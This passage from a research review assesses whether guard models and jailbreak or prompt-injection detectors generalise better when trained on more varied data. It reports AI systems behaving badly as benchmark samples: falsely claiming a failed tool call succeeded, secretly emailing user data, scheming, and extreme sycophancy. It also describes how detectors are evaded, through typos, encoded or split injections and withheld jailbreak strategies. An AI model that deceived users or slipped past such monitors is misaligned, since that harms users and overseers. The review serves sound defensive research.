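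The linear probe also failed on two new benign datasets that were not in the smaller collection. When David and colleagues held out APIGen-MT, a set of harmless conversations in which a model uses tools, the probe correctly passed only 0.4% of them. It passed 7.3% of xLAM, another benign tool-use dataset, when that was held out. Both failures occurred even though the other dataset was in training. The single-class mechanism is one plausible explanation, since InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which also involve tools, are almost entirely malicious. A probe that pools information across all the tokens passed 99.5% of xLAM but only 2.8% of APIGen-MT.

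### Adding and removing sources in GuardNet

Developers often learn about source diversity by repeatedly changing a detector's training data. *GuardNet* (Neves, da Cruz Filho and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of such changes for a small detector of jailbreaks and prompt injections. It reports F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of flagged prompts that are malicious) with recall.

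The first version of Neves and colleagues' detector scored well on its own training sources but had an F1 of 0.46 on an unseen dataset. Adding datasets that covered more languages, attack techniques and subtle injections raised F1 on held-out data to 0.87 without changing the architecture. Stronger regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, added only 0.048 when the datasets stayed the same. Later, the team had to drop several sources after a licence check, and F1 fell by about 0.16. Training for longer on the remaining data recovered only 0.023. They conclude that the dropped sources contained a variety of attacks that the others did not.

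That reading is reasonable, but dropping sources also shrank the training set, and the team did not try replacing the lost examples with more from the permitted sources. Training for longer did not make up for the missing data, but it only repeated the remaining examples, so the experiment does not show whether the missing data mattered for its variety or its volume.

The scores are also hard to compare. The main test set has only 50 prompts, which a language model wrote, and the researchers acknowledge that some resemble publicly known attacks. For the first two versions after the licence check, they report changes on other measures but give no score on this test set. When they added four datasets of varied attacks, F1 on the 50 prompts fell from 0.87 to 0.74, though they describe the new version as their best so far on a different measure. For the final system, raising the threshold from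 0.5 to 0.65 increased F1 from 0.77 to 0.92, about as large a change as losing the sources had caused.

On a separate test of 200 unseen prompts, the final system's F1 was only 0.714, even with the best threshold for that test, and it flagged 53% of the harmless prompts. Half of the 200 prompts are harmful, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 0.667. GuardNet's history supports choosing data sources by which attacks they add, but it is weak evidence that the resulting detector generalises.

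### Withholding whole types of attack

Grouping examples by type of attack can be more useful than grouping them by dataset, because attackers develop techniques that detectors weren't trained on. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*, Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) sorted about 1,500 jailbreaks by strategy and tested a fine-tuned text classifier on strategies missing from its training data.

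| Withheld strategy | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to act as a superior model | 100% |
| Claiming a special mode with full access | 100% |
| Asking the model to simulate a jailbreak | 96% |
| Asking the model to play a character | 96% |
| Giving an ethical reason to break the rules | 92% |

The first three strategies belong to one family, so when the classifier was tested on one of them, it had still trained on the other two. Ethical appeals were the most distinct, and the classifier missed more of these than of any other strategy. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that detection depends on how similar a new jailbreak is to the known ones. But the differences are small and do not follow similarity exactly. The classifier did no better on simulated jailbreaks, which had two related strategies in the training data, than on character role-play, even though removing character role-play,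 the most common strategy, took the most jailbreaks out of the training data.

Several features of the study probably made the task easier. People had labelled only ten ethical appeals, and a classifier with just over 80% accuracy assigned most of the strategy labels, so some prompts that used the withheld strategy may have stayed in training under another label. Nearly all the jailbreaks also came from one collection, so the detector had already seen that collection's style when it was tested on a withheld strategy. This could be why detection was so much better than in Fomin's tests on unseen datasets.

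Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, found a much larger drop. Akhi built 5,441 synthetic prompts and tried to remove obvious shortcuts. For example, malicious and benign instructions appear in the same positions, and some benign prompts use words typical of attacks. A fine-tuned classifier scored 100% on a random test split. When Akhi withheld three types of attack from training (encoded text, instructions split into parts, and attacks in other languages), accuracy fell to 75.5%. Labeling every prompt malicious would have scored 66.0%. The classifier caught every attack in the two groups most like its training data but only 18.2% of the encoded ones.

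Adding 24 examples of encoded and split attacks to a training set of 4,212 raised accuracy on a relevant subset of the test data from 66.7% to 96.5%. Changing the training-set size or model capacity had no comparable effect, which suggests that a few examples of the right kind can help more than many others. However, the 24 examples came from the same generator as the test prompts, so they prepared the classifier for attacks built in the same way.

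The classifier was trained on six types of attack, but it detected fewer than half of the injections in a public dataset from the company deepset. Covering more types within one synthetic source did not make it reliable on other sources. ProtectAI v2, an existing detector that Akhi did not retrain, caught all 300 encoded attacks in the synthetic data but missed about a fifth of the indirect injections. Akhi suggests that ProtectAI's developers had covered more types of attack in training. ProtectAI v2 also detected fewer than half of the deepset injections, so any extra coverage did not carry over to every source.

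Adding a few matching examples after deployment can also work. In *AdaptiveGuard*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found that Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% to 50% after they rewrote the same prompts using three attack techniques. They then built a smaller guard model that flags unfamiliar prompts and trains on them. It reached its best detection rate on a new attack after a median of two updates, while keeping an F1 of 85% on ordinary prompts. Such a system still has to flag examples of a new attack before it can adapt to it.

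### Changing the mix without changing the size

In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating the effect of data composition. They studied a jailbreak detector called MTK, which compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts, half of them malicious. They replaced 200 of the malicious references with one type of attack, which adds a string of characters to a harmful request. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary harmful prompts. They kept the number of references constant and reset the threshold each time to flag about 5% of harmless prompts from real users.

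| Model | Added type, control | Added type, targeted | Other 11 types, control | Other 11 types, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 0.0% | 70.6% | 55.5% | 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2% | 100.0% | 78.9% | 72.7% |
| Mistral | 35.7% | 32.4% | 41.7% | 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 0.9% | 100.0% | 55.9% | 49.2% |

On three models, the targeted examples greatly improved detection of the new type, and the number of examples cannot explain the gain. On Llama-3 and Vicuna, detection of the other 11 types became somewhat worse. On Mistral, the new examples did not improve detection of the new type, and they cut detection of the others by more than three quarters. A detector can therefore cover one more type of attack and still protect less overall.

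The experiment changes which attacks the references cover, but it does not vary the number of datasets at a fixed total number of examples. MTK is also unusual in that its score depends on the order in which the references rank around a prompt, so a probe trained by logistic regression might make different trade-offs. Still, the result is a reason not to judge a new source only by the attack it was meant to cover.

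Tehabsim and colleagues found a similar effect for the harmless prompts used to set the threshold. When they set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated dataset of instructions, MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the model. It flagged fewer when they set the threshold on an equally small sample of ToxicChat prompts, so the source of the calibration data mattered, and collecting more Dolly prompts would not have solved the problem.

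### Ordinary typos

A detector trained on many datasets can still miss attacks that contain ordinary typing mistakes. David and colleagues tested this with their 29-dataset collection by adding errors in spelling, capitalisation and punctuation to each test prompt, changing an average of 3.3 characters. Under cross-validation, with every dataset represented in training, the linear probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. Its AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so the loss of recall would have been easy to miss from AUROC alone.

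The linear probe failed mainly because it reads only the last token of the user's message. A typo sharply changes the activations at the affected token, but most of the change disappears within about ten tokens, so typos near the end of the message affect the probe most. A more complex classifier reading the same token lost just as much recall. Probes that combined information from the whole message lost at most 0.5 points, although some did much worse when typos affected every second word.

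David and colleagues also retrained the linear probe on prompts with random typos, without adding any new datasets. This raised recall on prompts with typos to 93.8%, recovering about 70% of the loss. A probe trained on activations from the end of a short, fixed text added after the user's message did better, with a recall of 98.7% on prompts with typos and 99.3% on clean ones.

The fixed text also helped on seven held-out datasets with both malicious and benign prompts, raising recall on clean prompts from 38.9% to 47.2% at a 1% false positive rate, with the threshold reset for each dataset. Overall LODO accuracy rose from 77.5% to 81.5%. This was a larger improvement than Fomin got from any of the seven remedies he tried, and it required no new sources or labels. David and colleagues did not train a probe on fewer than 29 datasets, so their study does not show whether one would have been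 even more sensitive to typos.

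## Moderation and refusal classifiers trained on combined datasets

Most of the experiments on jailbreak detectors changed the number of sources and the number of examples together. An older paper, *Robust Hate Speech Detection in Social Media* (Antypas and Camacho-Collados, 2023), compared a mixture of datasets with the best single dataset at the same size. The mixture performed better, but its advantage was smaller than when it also had more examples. Later work on guard models covers more kinds of harm but mostly does not control for dataset size.

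### Thirteen hate-speech datasets at a fixed size

Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected 13 datasets, kept only the English-language tweets, and removed near-duplicates, because several datasets had been collected with similar search terms. They reduced every labelling scheme to two classes, hate and not hate. The combined dataset has 83,230 tweets, a third of them hateful. The source datasets cover widely different subjects, including sexism, prejudice against East Asians during the Covid-19 pandemic, and candidates in the 2020 US election.

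They fine-tuned four language models, all tiny by current standards, on three training sets each. The first was the single dataset that gave that model its best average score. The second was a sample of the same size drawn from all the datasets in proportion to their size, with equal numbers of hateful and harmless tweets. The third was all 58,213 training tweets. The score is macro-F1, the mean of the F1 scores for hateful and harmless tweets. The table gives its average, in per cent, over test tweets from 12 of the datasets.

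| Language model | Tweets in the two smaller sets | Best single dataset | Mixed sample, same size | All data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTweet | 5,290 | 58.3 | 68.6 | 70.1 |
| BERT | 2,098 | 57.2 | 61.4 | 67.9 |
| TimeLMs | 1,146 | 61.0 | 64.0 | 70.7 |
| RoBERTa | 1,146 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 69.7 |

Without the size control, combining datasets improved the score by 9.6 to 11.8 points. With the control, the improvement was 10.3 points for BERTweet but only 2.7 to 4.2 for the others. Mixing accounts for nearly 90% of BERTweet's gain and 28% to 39% of the gain for the other three models, with the rest coming from the extra tweets. Sample size may explain the difference. A sample of 1,146 tweets from 13 datasets has fewer than 90 per dataset, while a sample of 5,290 has about 400. Zheng's bound similarly requires a minimum number of examples from each source.

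Much of the mixture's advantage comes from one test set, the tweets about East Asians. Models trained on a single dataset scored between 9.8 and 19.8 on it, and models trained on the same-size mixture scored about 50. Without that test set, the mixture's lead falls to 7.5 points for BERTweet and 1.9 for BERT, and the single dataset leads by 0.3 for TimeLMs and RoBERTa. The East Asian dataset is also 97% hateful, so, as with single-class sources, a classifier could do well on it by recognising the topic.

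The 12 test sets also measure coverage more than robustness, because the mixture included training tweets from the same source as each test set, while the single dataset matched only one. For an out-of-distribution test, Antypas and Camacho-Collados collected 171 new tweets from two campaign days in 2022, one for women's rights and one against homophobia. The same-size mixture beat the single dataset by 10 to 25 points on these, but only 20 of the tweets were hateful, and one person labelled them all.

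Class balance further complicates the result, because the mixed sample was half hateful while the single datasets were between 12% and 33% hateful. On the 171 new tweets, the mixed sample also beat the full data by 7 to 22 points, with less than a tenth of the examples. Both drew on the same sources, so diversity cannot explain that gap. Balance probably does, and Antypas and Camacho-Collados take the gap as a sign that balancing is important. Their experiment is good evidence that a mixture covers its own sources better than one dataset of equal size, but it is weak evidence about unseen sources.

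### When two sources disagree about the label

Combining datasets assumes that a label means the same thing in each. Two of the 13 datasets cover sexism, yet a BERTweet classifier trained on one scored 87 on that dataset's test tweets and 52 on the other's. The tweets may differ in style, but the two datasets may also use different definitions of sexism.

In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) broke down the published definitions of six hate-speech datasets into their components, such as which groups can be targets and whether incitement to violence counts. They then trained classifiers on each dataset and tested them on simple sentences written to isolate those components. The classifiers scored much lower on these sentences than on each dataset's own test set, which suggests that they had learned the data without learning the definition. A team choosing sources therefore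 can't rely on the published definitions to predict which labels will agree.

Antypas and Camacho-Collados included tweets from both the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and the Talat–Hovy dataset in their combined dataset, although the two sources define hate speech differently. They give the example "white men are trash", which is hate speech under the Measuring Hate Speech definition because it counts historically dominant groups as possible targets, but not under the Talat–Hovy definition, which covers racism and sexism but excludes dominant groups.

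Suppose the combined training data contain 30 sentences like this from Measuring Hate Speech, labelled as hate, and 10 from Talat–Hovy, labelled as not hate. If the classifier cannot tell the two groups apart, it gives them all the same probability p of being hateful, and training minimises

−30 log p − 10 log(1 − p).

The minimum is at p = 30/40 = 0.75, so the classifier flags these sentences. If Talat–Hovy had supplied 90 of them instead of 10, p would be 0.25 and the classifier would not flag them. The outcome depends on which dataset supplies more of these sentences, and labelling more in the same proportions would not change it.

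When datasets have conflicting labels, a more flexible classifier can reduce its training error further by recognising which dataset a sentence came from and applying that dataset's rule. This is true even when every dataset contains both classes. Recognising the training datasets doesn't determine which rule applies to a sentence from a new source.

How a guard model treats ambiguous content can change its F1 score by about seven points in either direction. Nvidia's Aegis dataset labels such content "Needs Caution", and the company released two guard models, a "defensive" one that counts it as harmful and a "permissive" one that counts it as harmless. *GuardReasoner* (Liu, Gao et al., 2025) lists F1 scores for both. On harmful prompts from WildGuard, a large public safety dataset, the defensive model scored 78.5 and the permissive one 71.5. On OpenAI's moderation test set, the defensive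 model scored 67.5 and the permissive one 74.7.

Showing the classifier the relevant policy along with the text removes the contradiction, because the same text can then have different labels under different policies. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained guard models this way on 19 sets of policies. They also trained comparison models on the same examples with the same procedure, except that every prompt contained one fixed list of 18 policies. On four datasets with unfamiliar policies, showing each dataset's own policies raised accuracy from 91.6% to 92.8% for one base model and from 91.8% to 93.0% for another. This small gain required no additional sources or labels.

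A fixed list of categories can miss unsafe responses. In one test case, a user asks how to make a timid dog aggressive, and the response suggests conditioning the dog's aggressive behaviour. The dataset labels the response unsafe, under "animal abuse". The fixed list has no such category, and the model trained with that list classified the response as safe.

### Adding datasets to a guard model

Liu, Gao and colleagues tested whether training on four safety datasets combined works better than training on only the largest. They trained guard models of three sizes either on WildGuard's training data alone (86,759 examples) or on a mixture that added Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat. The table shows F1 scores for detecting harmful prompts, harmful responses and refusals.

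| Model size | Training data | Harmful prompts | Harmful responses | Refusals | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | WildGuard | 63.0 | 72.1 | 88.0 | 74.3 |
| 1B | Four datasets | 70.7 | 78.0 | 68.1 | 74.7 |
| 3B | WildGuard | 58.4 | 74.2 | 88.2 | 73.6 |
| 3B | Four datasets | 78.1 | 66.8 | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| 8B | WildGuard | 74.3 | 74.7 | 87.7 | 78.9 |
| 8B | Four datasets | 66.1 | 79.8 | 56.6 | 67.5 |

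Liu, Gao and colleagues describe the two options as comparable, which fits the averages of the two smaller models, but the mixture was 11 points worse on the 8B model. The averages also obscure large changes in opposite directions. The mixture improved the detection of harmful prompts by almost 20 points on the 3B model and worsened it by 8 points on the 8B model.

The experiment did not control for size, since the mixture had about 50% more examples than WildGuard alone. If anything, the extra examples should have favoured the mixture, so the fact that it did not consistently do better is evidence against the idea that adding datasets reliably helps. The tests were only partly out-of-distribution, because some of the 13 benchmarks came from the training datasets, while others, such as HarmBench and OpenAI's moderation set, did not.

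The content of the examples had a larger and more consistent effect. GPT-4o wrote out the reasoning behind each label in the four datasets, and the guard models learned to produce that reasoning before their verdict. Their average F1 rose to between 81.0 and 83.3, with the same sources as the ordinary mixture and about as many examples.

Another experiment with this reasoning data appears to leave out one of the four datasets at a time, which comes closer to measuring the value of each source. Liu, Gao and colleagues present it as a test of training-set size, but the sizes they list exactly match what remains after removing one dataset. If so, leaving out BeaverTails (27,186 examples) lowered F1 on harmful prompts by 2.3 to 2.5 points, leaving out Aegis (10,798) lowered it by 0.1 to 0.8, and leaving out ToxicChat (2,801) lowered it by 0.2 to 0.5. BeaverTails is the largest of the three, so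 its effect may be due more to its number of examples than to its origin. However, Aegis has almost four times as many examples as ToxicChat and was not clearly more useful.

Li and colleagues report a more favourable result for adding datasets. They trained guard models on three mixtures of increasing size and measured accuracy on the test portions of four of the datasets.

| Training datasets | Approximate examples | Average accuracy |
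|---|---|---|
| Aegis, WildGuard | 12,000 | 82.9% |
| The same, plus SafeRLHF and BeaverTails | 30,000 | 84.4% |
| The same, plus OR-Bench and GuardSet-X | 49,000 | 85.7% |

They conclude that more varied sources generally improve performance. But they did not control for training set size, and the test data came from Aegis, WildGuard, SafeRLHF and BeaverTails. When they added SafeRLHF and BeaverTails to the training data, accuracy rose by more than two points on each of them and by 1.4 points on Aegis, but fell slightly on WildGuard. Most of the gain therefore came from training on the same sources used for testing.

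The last step, which added OR-Bench and GuardSet-X, looks more informative because neither dataset was in the test. OR-Bench consists mainly of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse, and the part of GuardSet-X used here covers workplace and education policies. But the comparison seems to contain a mistake. Li and colleagues say that none of the three models had a "cold start", an initial round of training on 1,383 worked explanations, but the scores for the largest mixture are identical to those they report elsewhere for a model that did. Other models that had the cold start and then trained on only the four tested datasets reached 86.3% to 87.1%, above the 85.7% for all six. The cold start could therefore explain the last improvement, so the experiment is not clear evidence that OR-Bench and GuardSet-X helped on these tests.

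### Reducing one dataset to 500 examples

In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) isolated the effect of example count by varying the number of training examples from a single source. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama guard model on WildGuard data with written reasoning and tested it on seven benchmarks, six of which came from other sources and were therefore out of distribution.

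The average F1 was 74.6 with 500 examples, below the Llama model's 77.4 without fine-tuning. It rose to 78.0 with 1,000 examples, 82.8 with 2,500 and 84.0 with 5,000. The full training set, which added tens of thousands more examples from the same source, raised it only to 84.1.

Even the rise in F1 up to 5,000 examples overstates the value of new data. Sreedhar and colleagues used five passes through the data at every size, so models with fewer examples also trained for fewer steps. When they trained on 500 examples for 50 passes, F1 reached 82.8, within 3% of the full-data result. By their stated settings, this is about 780 training steps, the same as five passes through 5,000 examples. Training longer on the 500 examples raised F1 by eight points, and using ten times as many examples for the same number of steps added only about one more.

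The 500-example result shows that reasoning-based guard models need few distinct examples. Sreedhar and colleagues treat it as evidence that these models need little diversity, but the 500 examples probably contained much of WildGuard's variety. They were a random sample of that dataset, which covers many kinds of harm and includes both jailbreaks and plain requests. Training on 500 near-identical prompts would have been a stricter test of whether diversity matters.

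The choice of dataset made little difference when the number of training examples was fixed. A model trained on 5,000 examples from a later version of Aegis scored 84.1, and one trained on 5,000 from WildGuard scored 84.2, even though WildGuard contains more adversarial prompts. Sreedhar and colleagues did not train a model on 2,500 examples from each, which would have shown whether a mixture does better than either dataset alone.

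One experiment added a different kind of source to 5,000 WildGuard examples, conversations labelled by whether each turn stays within the topics an operator allows. This raised F1 from 87.1 to 89.3 on a test of custom policies, some of which contradict the safety rules in the training data. Using the full WildGuard training set instead raised F1 only to 87.8. The conversations also increased the number of examples, and repeated runs of the same model varied by about a point. Still, the result suggests that data about following an operator's rules help a classifier apply new rules more than additional data about harm does.

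### From prompts to agent traces

Most guard models are trained on prompts and responses, but AI agents produce long records of tool calls, results and messages to other agents. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on several formats helps guard models handle such records. They took 1,000 cases from four public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite them as conversations, agent traces and traces of several agents working together. A prompt that asks for private data might become a trace in which an agent leaks the data through a tool.

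They fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter guard model on the resulting 8,482 examples, then repeated the training without one format. ATBench tests the model on agent traces recorded in an unfamiliar layout, while PolicyGuardBench and DynaBench test it on unfamiliar policies. All scores are F1.

| Training data | Examples removed | ATBench | PolicyGuardBench | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five formats | 0 | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
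| Without prompts | 1,000 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 74.7 |
| Without responses | 496 | 66.0 | 64.5 | 74.8 |
| Without conversations | 1,000 or 2,000 | 66.3 | 64.4 | 74.8 |
| Without agent traces | 3,992 | 62.4 | 60.5 | 73.8 |
| Without multi-agent traces | 1,994 | 63.1 | 63.2 | 73.8 |

The tests are out-of-distribution in layout or policy, but the experiment did not control for training set size. Agent traces make up 47% of the examples, so removing them shrinks the training set far more than removing any other format. However, size is unlikely to fully explain the drops on ATBench. Removing the multi-agent traces lowered the ATBench score almost as much as removing the single-agent ones, even though it removed half as many examples. The paper gives two different counts for the conversations. If the higher one is right, removing conversations took out as many examples as removing multi-agent traces,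 but lowered the ATBench score by 0.1 points instead of 3.3. Resemblance to the test data is a better explanation, since ATBench consists of agent traces.

The formats are not separate sources in the usual sense, because they all present the same 1,000 cases and one process generated the new versions. Adding training data that closely matched the test had a similarly narrow effect. When Pham and colleagues included data built from PolicyGuardBench's own training set, F1 rose by 5.5 points on that benchmark but by less than half a point on the other two.

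In this experiment, a few thousand examples in the right formats also raised F1 far above what a million in other formats had achieved. Pham and colleagues began with Qwen3Guard, which according to Li and colleagues had trained on 1.19 million labelled prompt–response pairs, and which had an F1 of only 9.8 on ATBench. Ordinary fine-tuning on the 8,482 new examples raised this to 46.7, and a method that also teaches the model to represent versions of the same case similarly raised it to 66.4.

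An F1 of 66.4 is weaker than the rise from 9.8 suggests, because a classifier that flags every trace would score about the same when half the traces are unsafe. Qwen3Guard's F1 of 9.8 means it missed nearly all the unsafe traces, so part of the improvement may come from flagging unfamiliar input more readily. AUROC would have helped to distinguish this from a better ability to rank unsafe traces above safe ones.

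Large synthetic datasets can also draw their text from many sources. For *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), a team at Ant Group had 74 open language models write attacks on AI agents, each paired with a similar harmless request. The resulting training set had about 935,000 queries. The team's guard models scored at least 94 on its own benchmarks, and the largest model scored 91.3 on queries adapted from five public benchmarks.

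That drop understates the difference in difficulty, because 67% of the adapted queries were attacks, and flagging every query would have scored 80.5. The team had also converted the queries to the training data's format and relabelled them under its own rules, which removed two of the usual reasons classifiers fail on a new source. The result shows that a classifier trained on one large, varied synthetic dataset can handle content from other sources when the format and labels match, but it does not separate the effect of having 74 writers from the effect of having 935,000 queries.

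### Refusal classifiers

Most of the evidence on classifiers that decide whether to refuse a request comes from results on harmful prompts, where adding datasets had mixed effects and adding WildGuard examples beyond 5,000 helped little. A good score on harmful prompts is not enough, because these classifiers must also allow harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as those in OR-Bench. Labels are especially likely to conflict on these requests, since operators disagree about which ones to refuse.

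Classifiers that label responses as refusals have a simpler task, and policies should conflict less on it, because a reply that declines a request is a refusal whether or not the request was harmful. But mixing datasets reduced performance most consistently on this task. In the GuardReasoner experiment, adding three datasets to WildGuard lowered F1 on refusals by 20 points for the 1B model, 15 for the 3B model and 31 for the 8B model.

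The mixture still contained all the WildGuard data, so the models lost no relevant examples. The refusal tests also mostly resembled that data, since 1,777 of the 2,276 responses came from WildGuard's own test set. Liu, Gao and colleagues do not explain the drop. Aegis, BeaverTails and ToxicChat, which their creators labelled for harm, may have diluted the refusal task or introduced unreliable refusal labels. A guard model might then confuse safe responses with refusals. Training on written reasoning from the same four datasets brought F1 on refusals back to between 86.0 and 89.6, so the drop was avoidable without removing any source.

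The remaining 499 responses came from XSTest, which was not in the training data. After the full training procedure, the 1B and 8B models scored higher on XSTest (91.3 and 93.7) than on WildGuard's test set (87.7 and 88.9), but the 3B model scored lower (80.3 against 87.5). Refusal detection can therefore work on a new source, but not consistently. Comparisons with other models on XSTest are unreliable because the refusal scores listed for WildGuard's guard model and six others are identical to their scores for detecting harmful responses, which looks like a copying error.

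These experiments changed the number of sources and the number of examples together, so they cannot separate the two effects on refusal detection. They also did not withhold any style of refusal from training. Several language models wrote the responses in WildGuard, so its refusals probably vary in wording, but a classifier could still rely on stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". A researcher could check this by training a classifier on open refusals alone and testing it on replies that change the subject or answer only a harmless part of the question. The researcher could then replace some of the open refusals with evasive ones from another model, keeping the number of training examples fixed, and repeat the test.

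## Guard models tested on alignment failures they never saw

Most tests of guard models trained on combined safety datasets cover kinds of harm that also appear in the training data. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, withheld whole types of failure from training, such as lying about a tool's output. They then added other types to the training data, one at a time and then six together. They conclude that more diverse data does not reliably help with new failures. Their results support a more favourable view of diverse data, but they can't fully separate the effect of adding failure types from the effect of adding examples.

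### The MOOD benchmark

Existing guard models were trained on large safety datasets, so it is hard to know which failures are new to them. Feng and colleagues avoided this problem by training their own guard models on a narrow dataset. They call the resulting benchmark MOOD, short for Misalignment Out Of Distribution.

The training set has 85,164 conversations and is close to single-source. The researchers took prompts from HH-RLHF, a public collection of preference data, and had a language model answer them with varying levels of harmful intent. A second model scored the harm in each conversation, and the researchers used the scores to label it safe or unsafe. They also assembled seven test sets, each with a type of failure that the training set was meant to exclude.

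| Failure type | Example | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The assistant answers a question about sabotaging an aircraft, written in a simple letter code | 583 |
| Missing tools | A tool returns an error, and the assistant says it has created the playlist | 1,458 |
| Hidden tool calls | Asked whether 17 is prime, the assistant also emails out the user's data without saying so | 1,488 |
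| Insecure code | The assistant writes a web app that lets an attacker tamper with its database | 1,998 |
| Scheming | In its written reasoning, the assistant plans to lead an angry driver into danger | 1,006 |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant lavishes praise on a user for asking about skipping a check on spark plugs | 2,203 |
| Controlling | The assistant urges a shopper without a receipt to lie and make a scene | 1,499 |

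The prompts for the last three types come from the same collection as the training prompts, so only the responses are unusual. An automated check found possible examples of controlling behaviour in 7.8% of the training conversations it sampled, compared with at most 2.9% for any other type. Feng and colleagues attribute most of these matches to errors by the model doing the checking. If some are real, the guard models were trained on some examples of controlling behaviour.

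The researchers set the threshold to give a 1% false positive rate on 2,160 safe test conversations built the same way as the training data. They then measured recall on each failure type at that threshold.

With Gemma 2 9B as the base model, the guard caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations like those in its training data. Among the seven failure types withheld from training, it caught only 2.8% of the hidden tool calls, 0.6% of the missing-tool cases and none of the insecure code. Feng and colleagues report an average recall of 38.8%, but this includes the unsafe conversations. The average across the withheld types is 31.3%, which is the better baseline for judging generalisation.

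### Adding one failure type or six

If adding other failure types to the training data raises recall on a withheld type, diversity may not be the reason, because some types resemble each other. For example, adding hidden tool calls raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. A guard trained on six extra types might therefore do better only because one of them resembles the withheld type.

Feng and colleagues tried to allow for this by comparing two conditions. In the "union" condition, they trained a separate guard model with each extra type. For a withheld type i, they counted a conversation x as caught if

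Sⱼ(x) > tⱼ for at least one j ≠ i,

where Sⱼ is the score from the guard trained with extra type j and tⱼ is that guard's threshold. In the "all-but-one" condition, a single guard trained on all six other types and had to catch the conversation alone.

Both conditions can benefit from a type that resembles the withheld one. The researchers therefore reason that if the single guard catches more, the difference must come from learning from varied data together, and they treat it as the effect of diversity.

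The table gives recall on Gemma 2 9B, in per cent. The "best single addition" column shows the highest recall among the six separate guards for each type.

| Withheld type | Baseline | Best single addition | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3 | 59.9 | 68.6 | 61.2 |
| Missing tools | 0.6 | 28.4 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8 | 20.8 | 23.5 | 40.7 |
| Insecure code | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
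| Scheming | 37.1 | 57.5 | 58.4 | 81.6 |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9 | 56.1 | 58.8 | 58.2 |
| Controlling | 82.7 | 87.0 | 90.7 | 88.5 |
| Average | 31.3 | 44.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |

The all-but-one guard did much better than the union on scheming and hidden tool calls, about as well on four other types, and seven points worse on jailbreaks. Feng and colleagues conclude that diversity helps with some failures but that the effect is not robust, so developers should not rely on it alone.

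They repeated the experiment on five other base models. The next table gives average recall over the seven withheld types.

| Base model | Baseline | Best single addition | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.4 | 31.5 | 34.3 | 36.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 31.3 | 44.3 | 47.0 | 51.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 32.9 | 45.7 | 49.4 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 21.5 | 28.8 | 32.6 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 24.0 | 39.0 | 42.0 | 39.6 |
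| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.5 | 39.2 | 42.3 | 41.9 |

Scheming was the only type on which the all-but-one guard beat the union for every base model, by between 5 and 34 points. The union was always ahead on controlling behaviour, though by only 0.2 points on the largest Qwen model. The large gain on hidden tool calls did not appear on every base model. The all-but-one guard caught 45.0% of them on Gemma 2 27B but only 0.5% on Qwen2.5 32B, where the union caught 3.9%.

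### How lenient the union is

The union has an advantage over the all-but-one guard because it can flag more than 1% of safe conversations. Each of its six guards may flag 1%, so the total is higher if they flag different ones.

Medical researchers face the same problem when they count a patient as ill if any of several tests is positive. If the tests are independent, the share of healthy people who pass all of them is the product of the shares who pass each one, a formula given in *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests*. For six guards that is 0.99⁶, or about 94.1%, so the union would flag about 5.9% of safe conversations. Even without independence, the combined false positive rate cannot exceed the sum of the separate rates, which is 6% here. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* notes this limit for two tests.

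Feng and colleagues do not report the union's actual false positive rate. It is probably well below 6%, because the six guards share most of their training data and likely make many of the same mistakes. But even a small excess over 1% affects the comparison. Letting the baseline Gemma 2 9B guard flag 2% of safe conversations instead of 1% raised its average recall from 38.8% to 44.1%, a gain about as large as the all-but-one guard's lead over the union on the same base model. With equal false positive rates, that lead could be roughly twice as large, and the union's small leads on the two larger Qwen models could disappear.

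A fairer union would take the highest of the six scores for each conversation and set one threshold on that maximum. Feng and colleagues did this for a different purpose, with five guards trained on the original data. Their average recall was 37.1%, slightly lower than the 38.8% with one guard.

The best single addition also avoids the problem, since it is one guard with a 1% false positive rate. The all-but-one guard had higher average recall than the best single addition on all six base models, by 0.6 to 7.5 points. This comparison favours the single additions, because picking the best one for each type requires examples of the new failure. The all-but-one guard did worse than the best single addition in 14 of the 42 combinations of base model and failure type.

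Training the all-but-one guard on varied failures gave it higher recall than the baseline in 37 of the 42 combinations and lower recall in only three. The main exception is insecure code, where recall never exceeded 10.2%. Feng and colleagues are right that training on varied failures together does not reliably beat the union, but the comparison with the baseline is more useful to a developer who does not know what the next failure will look like.

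### Failure types or examples

If the researchers added each test set in full, the all-but-one guards trained on 8,032 to 9,652 additional conversations, only 9% to 11% more than the original training set. The added conversations raised average recall on withheld types by more than 20 points on Gemma 2 9B.

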